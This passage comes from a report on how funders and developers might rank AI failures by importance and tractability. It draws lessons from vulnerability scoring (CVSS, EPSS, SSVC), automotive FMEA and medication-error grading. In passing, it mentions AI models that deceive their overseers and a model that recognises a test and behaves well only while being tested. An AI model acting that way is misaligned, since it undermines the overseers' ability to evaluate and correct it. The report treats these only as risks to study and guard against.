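| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
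| Rules for what AI agents may access | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Recommendations for responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Online hub of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The guidance hub has the highest cost-effectiveness score and the lowest importance score of the 20 projects whose scores appear in the paper. Confidential computing is nearly five times as important but about a hundred times less cost-effective. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives a combined measure of effort and existing work, which is roughly 2,000 for confidential computing and about 4 for the hub. In the IAPS survey, confidential computing was also among the most important areas but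 fairly low on tractability.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest, and that no single actor can address them all. The easier ones tend to be shared tools that the field lacks, while the important ones often require government action or deep technical research. For example, a small charity could probably set up a website of security guidance, but sanctions against a country that steals a model's weights would require the US government.

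The published scores probably exaggerate this conflict between importance and ease. Gekker and colleagues give scores only for projects near the top of at least one list. A project that was both unimportant and difficult would not appear, so the unimportant projects in the table are almost bound to be easy. The full set of 68 projects might show a weaker pattern or none. Some of the published scores also don't fit the pattern. Audit protocols, for example, came eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness, although Gekker and colleagues left them out of their main list of cost-effective priorities.

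The way Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings also gives some experts a lot of influence. Experts rated projects from 1 to 5, and the team converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how it had described them to the experts. A single 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s. The published average and spread for the guidance hub imply that 12 people rated its importance and only one gave it a 5, which supplied 100 of the hub's 105 points. Without that rating, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have been about 0.12, well outside the top ten.

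Irregular also has a commercial interest in the agenda, which recommends more of the red-teaming and security assessments that the company sells. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs that it had affected the method or recommendations. That is a reasonable precaution, though a funder might still want a second opinion on the recommendations for red-teaming and security assessments.

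### Ratings of mitigation measures

Ideally, experts would rate a particular remedy against a particular risk. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closest to this in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take. For each measure, the experts considered four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and threats to public safety such as chemical or biological weapons.

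Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that this would effectively reduce it. The range was 70% to 86% for assessing risks before a model's release and 62% to 87% for having outsiders audit the model. A single score for each measure would hide these differences between risks. Experts who left comments thought emergency drills would help with sudden dangers but less with slow ones such as bias.

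At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. Checking customers' identities before giving them access to risky models was most often called infeasible, by 9% of experts, followed by "unlearning", or removing a dangerous ability from a model, at 8%.

These figures sound much more encouraging than the IAPS ratings, but the two groups answered different questions, so both could be right. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. "Not feasible" meant only that the science was not mature enough. Their list included advanced security for model weights, which nearly all the experts thought was possible, while the IAPS respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much on access control.

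Expert agreement also doesn't show how large an effect would be. If 90% of experts agree that a measure would effectively reduce a risk, they may be thinking of a reduction of 10% or 80%. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully consider costs and that some participants worried about the "ifs" in carrying out the measures. People from industry, who might know most about those costs, made up only 8% of the sample.

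Audits and incident reporting did well in both Uuk and colleagues' survey and the security agenda. This is encouraging despite these limits, because the two groups had different expertise and answered different questions. A funder could reasonably put more trust in a measure that does well under several methods than in one that comes first under a single formula.

### What tractability rankings favour

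Ordering failures by tractability is attractive because, unlike a severity ranking, it makes people consider what their money would achieve. Funders can sometimes choose problems that are both important and tractable. In the IAPS survey, 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one research area 4 or more for both importance and tractability.

However, these rankings tend to favour work with measurable results. The IAPS definition of tractability refers to "measurable" advances, and nine of the 15 most promising areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. After two years, a team that builds a new test can count the models it has tested. Another team might discover why models deceive people, which could be more valuable, but it would have no figure to report until someone turned the discovery into a remedy.

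O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year limit puts long projects at a disadvantage. One of their examples of important but difficult work is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal knowledge that its ordinary answers don't show. Respondents rated it 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. If a project like this needs ten years of steady work, a funder who judges it every two years by what the next two will achieve could reject it five times and be no closer to a solution after a decade.

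A low tractability rating can also be self-fulfilling. If funders avoid a problem because it looks difficult, few people will work on it and nobody will find an easier approach. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* estimates that only about 120 people have done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against existential risks, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. Several of the areas rated least tractable in the IAPS survey are in this field. With so few people working on these problems, slow progress so far is weak evidence that they are hard.

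Ratings go out of date too. O'Brien and colleagues note that new challenges had emerged by the time they published, including some from models trained to reason at length before answering. They also suggest encouraging the use of AI to speed up reliability and security research. If this works, $10 million will buy more research than respondents assumed in early 2025, especially where researchers can test ideas quickly on a computer. Progress on supply chains or government policy may speed up much less, so the order could change as well as the scores. O'Brien and colleagues want to develop a continuously updated version of the survey.

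Another weakness is that people can only rate the remedies they know about. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) describes the range of possible mitigations for AI agents as "effectively unbounded" and uses an expert report to choose which ones to cover. That is a practical way to limit a study. But a failure may look intractable only because the best remedy is missing from the list, so "no good remedy known" would be a more accurate label than "intractable".

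A remedy may also cause harm. One IAPS respondent worried that research on forecasting models' abilities, the most promising area in the survey, could help companies make models more powerful. The formula can account for this if the funder subtracts any harm the remedy adds. Neither the survey's promise score nor the agenda's measure of cost-effectiveness subtracts this harm.

### Preventing a failure and limiting its damage

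*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Halving either one halves the expected harm, but the two may require different work, so a failure that is hard to prevent may still be easy to make less harmful.

Voice-cloning fraud is a plausible example of a failure whose harm is easier to reduce than to prevent. Suppose fraudsters use cloned voices to take $5,000 from each of 1,000 people a year, for a total of $5 million. A bank could spend $1 million on software that recognises cloned voices and prevents 10% of the frauds, saving $500,000. Or it could spend the same amount on holding large transfers to new accounts for a day. The fraudsters would still fool as many people, but if 60% of the victims realised in time and cancelled the payment, they would save $3 million. A database that recorded only the tractability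 of prevention would make spending on this failure look like a poor use of money.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* divides resilience into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. In the fraud example, customers who have never heard of voice cloning are more vulnerable. The one-day hold helps the bank cope with an attack, and studying the attempts that succeeded could help it adapt. Much of this work falls to banks and the public, so a list of measures for AI developers might leave it out.

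Limiting the damage has drawbacks. The hold would inconvenience honest customers, and it wouldn't spare a man the fright of hearing his daughter beg for money. Limiting damage also works only while the harm is reversible. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recover every copy, and no later payment can undo a mass killing. Prevention should get more of the budget where recovery is unlikely.

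### Severe risks that look intractable

When a severe risk is rated low on tractability, readers should check who gave the rating and what budget they had in mind. If the rating is low only because $10 million is too little to address the problem, a small funder can leave it to a government or join with other funders. The small funder should check that a larger one has taken the problem on, because if every small funder leaves it to the government, it may get no money at all.

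Part of a problem is sometimes easier to solve than the whole. RAND's secure data centres might protect the few models that handle military secrets, though they would not protect every model that the public uses. This is a gain, as long as nobody records the wider problem as solved.

A small experiment can also be worth more than its direct results. Imagine a $100 million programme with a 10% chance of working. Success would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 1% to 0.9%, avoiding 1,000 deaths on average. Given the 10% chance of success, the programme would avoid 100 deaths on average, or one per $1 million. Suppose a $2 million pilot could reliably show whether the approach works. The funder would then pay for the full programme only one time in ten, so the average cost would fall to $12 million, and each $1 million would avoid about eight deaths. A real pilot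 would be less reliable, but the example shows why a poor rating for a whole programme doesn't rule out paying for its first step.

If there is still no promising way to make a system safe, people can avoid creating the danger or prepare to live with it. Saeri and colleagues mention societal adaptation as well as restricting or pausing AI. These responses have their own drawbacks and chances of success. A company can decline to release a model next week, while a pause that covers its competitors may require years of negotiation between governments. Engineers who call a risk intractable may be right about every technical remedy they know yet have no special knowledge of whether such an agreement is possible.

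## What happened in older safety fields that had to choose an order?

The surveys that rate AI problems for tractability are too recent for anyone to know whether following them prevents more harm. Security teams, car makers and hospitals have spent decades deciding which failures to fix first. In software security, researchers have measured how much work different orderings waste and how many attacks they miss.

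### Severity and likelihood in software security

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system. The public catalogue of these flaws gained 25,068 entries in 2022, far more than most companies can deal with. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies that found a median monthly repair rate of only 15.5% of open flaws.

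Most companies have decided which security flaws to fix by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades severity from 0 to 10. An analyst records how an attacker could reach the flaw, whether the attack needs a password or a victim's help, and how much it would expose, alter or disable. A formula turns these answers into a score, and a score of 7 or higher counts as "high" or "critical". The score doesn't include the likelihood of an attack, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that CVSS is not a measure of risk.

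The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that missing chance. It gives the probability, updated daily, that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers trained a machine learning model on records of past attacks and on 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as who made the software and whether anyone has published code for attacking it. A company can also fix the flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

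Jacobs and colleagues compare these rules on two measures. *Efficiency* is the share of repaired flaws that attackers went on to use, and *coverage* is the share of attacked flaws that the team had repaired. If a team repairs 100 flaws, and attackers use 20 of those and 30 others, its efficiency is 20% and its coverage is 40%. These are the results for December 2022:

| Rule | Share of all flaws to repair | Efficiency | Coverage |
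|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | about 6%* | 82.1% |
| EPSS of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | about 46%* | 82% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| EPSS, with the same amount of work | about 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |
| Everything in the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |

*Calculated from the study's other figures.

A team that ordered repairs by severity would have had to repair 110,000 flaws to get the coverage that EPSS offered with 14,000. About 94% of its work would have gone on flaws that nobody attacked that month. Following the KEV catalogue would have wasted much less work but missed nearly all the attacks. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reported a similar comparison with newer data in March 2025. Repairing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more meant repairing 50.7% of flaws, while EPSS achieved similar coverage with 6%.

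The people who build EPSS ran both comparisons, though, and they counted any recorded attempt as an attack, even if it failed. Their sensors mostly detect attacks that arrive over a network. EPSS learns from the same kind of data, so the comparisons somewhat favored it.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a different test. They took flaws published between March and December 2025, reconstructed their EPSS and CVSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% under each system. They counted how many of these CISA added to its catalogue over the next 180 days. Of the 40 flaws that CISA added, 16 were in the top 5% by EPSS and 5 were in the top 5% by CVSS. For flaws published in early 2026, however, CVSS did better, with 4 of 11 to EPSS's 3.

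Tied scores explain part of this. CVSS has at most 101 possible scores, and so many flaws scored exactly 9.8 that the score alone decided only 241 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. The rest went to the tied flaws that came out earliest. CVSS would have caught 9 flaws with the best possible choice among the tied flaws, still well behind EPSS, and 3 with the worst. In early 2026, the choice among tied flaws could have put either system ahead.

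This problem is worse with coarser scales. The MIT tracker sorts 1,600 AI incidents into five levels for each type of harm, so at least one level must hold 320 or more. Someone who can investigate only 50 incidents will often need a second rule to choose among incidents at the same level, and that rule may affect the choice more than the severity scale.

CVSS scores also vary with the person who assigns them. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed CVSS users and asked 59 of them to grade flaws again nine months later, and 68% changed a severity rating. In April, NIST (2026), which runs the US vulnerability database, stopped trying to analyse every new flaw, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It now gives priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, among others, as MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports. NIST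 therefore decides which flaws to analyse first partly by evidence of attacks.

### The case against relying on EPSS

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) judge EPSS much less favourably in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They looked up the earlier EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalogue. Fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score.

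A 50% threshold is demanding because most flaws are never attacked, and a flaw with a 10% chance of attack can still rank above nearly all the others. In 2022, a threshold of only 8.8% gave 82% coverage. The missing scores are a more serious problem. A company can reasonably use EPSS to decide what to repair first, but it would be a mistake to treat a low or missing score as evidence that a flaw is safe.

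Estimates can also change quickly. One flaw published on 19 December 2025 had an EPSS score of 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after a month. Over the same period its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8, because Martinuz and Ceravolo's rules switched to a different provider's score, and the flaw dropped off the CVSS list. CISA added it to the catalogue in March.

### Decision trees instead of scores

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a short series of questions that lead to a decision. In CISA's version, an organisation answers whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how it would affect the organisation's work and the public's wellbeing. The answers lead to one of four labels: "Track", "Track*", "Attend" or "Act". "Track" means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule,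 and "Act" means repairing it as soon as possible. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that software suppliers, who write the repairs, can use different questions from the companies that install them.

In CISA's decision tree, a flaw's urgency depends heavily on the stated effect on the organisation's work and the public. When Koscinski and colleagues ran 600 Microsoft flaws through the tree with that effect set to "medium", the three most urgent groups held 58 flaws. With it set to "high", those groups held more than half. A hospital and a hobby website probably should get different answers, though this variation would be a defect in a universal ranking.

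In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set repair deadlines using a similar list of questions: whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether it would give them total control. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to repair the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

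Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency can also change its deadline by taking a system off the internet. This gives the agency some credit for limiting a danger before anyone can remove it. Nobody knows yet whether the order will reduce break-ins, and a former head of CISA's KEV team doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

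Severity still has a place in these rules. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) first selects flaws that are in the KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, then uses CVSS to set aside the less severe ones. On 28,377 flaws, this method covered 85.6% of those that security companies had reported as exploited, with about 95% less urgent work than using CVSS alone. Severity seems to have worked quite well as a second filter, though badly as the only criterion.

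### How far the security results apply to AI

The studies count every attacked flaw equally. A flaw that let criminals shut down a hospital adds no more to coverage than one that somebody once tried to exploit without success. The studies therefore show that EPSS predicts attacks well, which is what its developers designed it for, but not that its users prevent more harm per repair. A rule that predicted fewer attacks could still prevent more harm if it predicted the worst ones.

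EPSS also depends on a lot of feedback. Its developers see attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month, so they soon learn which of their predictions were wrong. Something similar might work for common AI failures, such as voice-cloning fraud or chatbots that misstate refund policies, if companies shared their records. It couldn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no examples to train on.

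Software flaws are also unusual because the supplier has often already written a patch. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if there is clear guidance on what to do about it. Security teams can therefore mostly assume that a repair exists and concentrate on which flaws to repair. A developer whose model deceives its overseers may have no fix available.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often need to rank failures before they have built anything, when there are no accidents to count. Many use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which began in the US military in the 1940s and later spread to car makers. A team lists how each part of a design could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next.

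Traditionally, the team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often the cause is likely to arise) and for detection. A 10 for detection means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the problem. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and starts with the failure that has the highest number.

Suppose the clinic from earlier sections applies this to its prescription system:

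| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system prescribes a fatal dose | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| The system prints the clinic's logo crookedly | 2 | 10 | 4 | 80 |

The clinic would have no reason to deal with the fatal dose first. If, like some companies, it worked only on failures that scored above 100, it would ignore both.

The underlying problem is that the ratings are ordinal, so they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times as bad. CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* makes the same point about the answers in an SSVC tree. Active attacks are worse than published attack code, but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

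Multiplication treats the labels as real quantities, so changing the labels can change the ranking even when the facts stay the same. The clinic could renumber its ten severity levels 5.5, 6, 6.5 and so on up to 10 without changing their order. The fatal dose would still score 80 (10 × 4 × 2), but the crooked logo would now score 240 (6 × 10 × 4). If the clinic instead changed only the top one of the original numbers, from 10 to 20, the fatal dose would score 160 and the logo 80.

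The occurrence ratings add another distortion, because each step can represent a very different change in frequency. In the American car industry's 2008 manual, a rating of 10 meant at least one failure in 10, and a 4 meant one in 10,000. The crooked logo would be about a thousand times as common as the fatal dose, but its rating is only two and a half times as high. The IAPS promise score, which multiplies average ratings of importance and tractability, has the same basic fault.

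In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaced the priority number with a lookup table. The table assigns each combination of the three ratings an "action priority" of high, medium or low, giving most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The fatal dose is a high priority and the crooked logo a low one. When the priority is high, the team has to improve its controls or write down why the existing ones are adequate.

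A lookup table avoids multiplying ratings, but someone still has to decide what goes in each cell. People can dispute those decisions, but they can at least see them. A multiplied score hides the same trade-offs, including how many crooked logos are as bad as one death.

The table also can't correct a bad rating. Even a deadly failure gets a low priority if the team gives it an occurrence of 1, which means the design makes the cause impossible. That may be reasonable for a plug that won't fit the wrong socket. But an AI developer that wrongly assumed its model could not deceive anyone would also give deception a 1, and deception would get a low priority.

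Car makers can often base their occurrence ratings on earlier cars with similar parts, and they can test detection by planting faults to see whether inspectors find them. AI developers have less evidence for both ratings. A new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so a good detection rating could be misleading. FMEA's first step, in which a team writes down possible failures and their consequences before anyone is hurt, is probably more useful to AI developers than its ratings.

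### Harm and preventability in medicine

Hospitals usually grade the harm from an error and judge separately whether anyone could have prevented it. For medication errors, many use an index that a group of American health organisations, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), introduced in 1996:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Something could have caused an error, but no error occurred |
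| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | The error may have contributed to a death |

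The clinic's overdose belongs in category F. If the pharmacist had caught it, it would have been in category B. CSET's early scale for AI incidents gave a near miss the same grade as the harm it almost caused, and many AI reporting laws leave near misses out. The medical index includes near misses and grades them separately from injuries. If a hospital's B cases rise while its F cases fall, its checks may be getting better at catching mistakes, or its staff may just be reporting more of them.

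The order isn't perfect. A patient whose heart stops but who recovers completely is in category H, above a patient in category G who goes permanently blind. Many people would rank those two the other way round.

Pharmacists often judge preventability with a set of questions that Glen Schumock and James Thornton published in 1992. The questions include whether the dose was wrong for the patient's age, weight or illness, whether the patient had reacted badly to the drug before, and whether staff had skipped a necessary blood test. One "yes" is enough to class the reaction as preventable. The clinic's overdose qualifies because the dose was ten times too high.

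Other scales ask reviewers for an overall judgement, and reviewers often disagree. In 2001 the physicians Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study in which 14 doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. The reliability of their preventability ratings was only 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so one doctor's opinion that a death was preventable was a poor guide to another's.

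The answer also depended heavily on what counted as preventable. The doctors rated almost 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. After adjusting for the variation between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best possible care. Many of the patients were so ill that avoiding the error would not have kept them alive for long.

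These doctors agreed poorly even though they had full medical records and a shared idea of good care. Annotators who work from news reports about a new technology will probably agree even less. An AI incident database that adds a tractability column would therefore need several independent ratings of each incident and should publish how much they differ. It should also define "preventable", which can mean anything from a slightly delayed death to a full recovery.

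Preventability is also narrower than tractability. A doctor who calls a death preventable means that known good practice would probably have avoided it. The doctor isn't estimating what it would cost to make every ward follow that practice, or how many other patients this would help. Many AI failures have no agreed good practice to compare with yet, so a question like "Did the developer skip a necessary test?" may have no clear answer.

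### Base rates, change and unprecedented harm

All three fields rely on base rates, meaning how often something normally happens, and there are hardly any for rare AI disasters. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 10,000 AI systems each have an independent 0.03% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Together they would cause about three catastrophes in an average year, but there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). One year without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out that rate with much confidence.

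Security teams also face rapid change, and they handle it by constantly collecting data. The third version of EPSS became slightly less accurate over two years, and its developers replaced it. The fifth version, from June 2026, raised the model's performance score from 0.514 to 0.633, where 1 would be perfect, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The developers could check this improvement because new attacks had provided thousands of cases. AI developers, however, may replace a model before researchers have collected enough serious incidents to learn how it fails, and its successor may fail differently.

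Security teams can also tolerate many missed flaws. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither the CVSS nor the EPSS list, both in 2025 and in early 2026. A company breached through one of these flaws can usually restore its systems, fix the flaw and carry on. An ordering that missed half of all AI failures might likewise be acceptable for refund errors, but not for a failure that could kill a million people the first time it happened.
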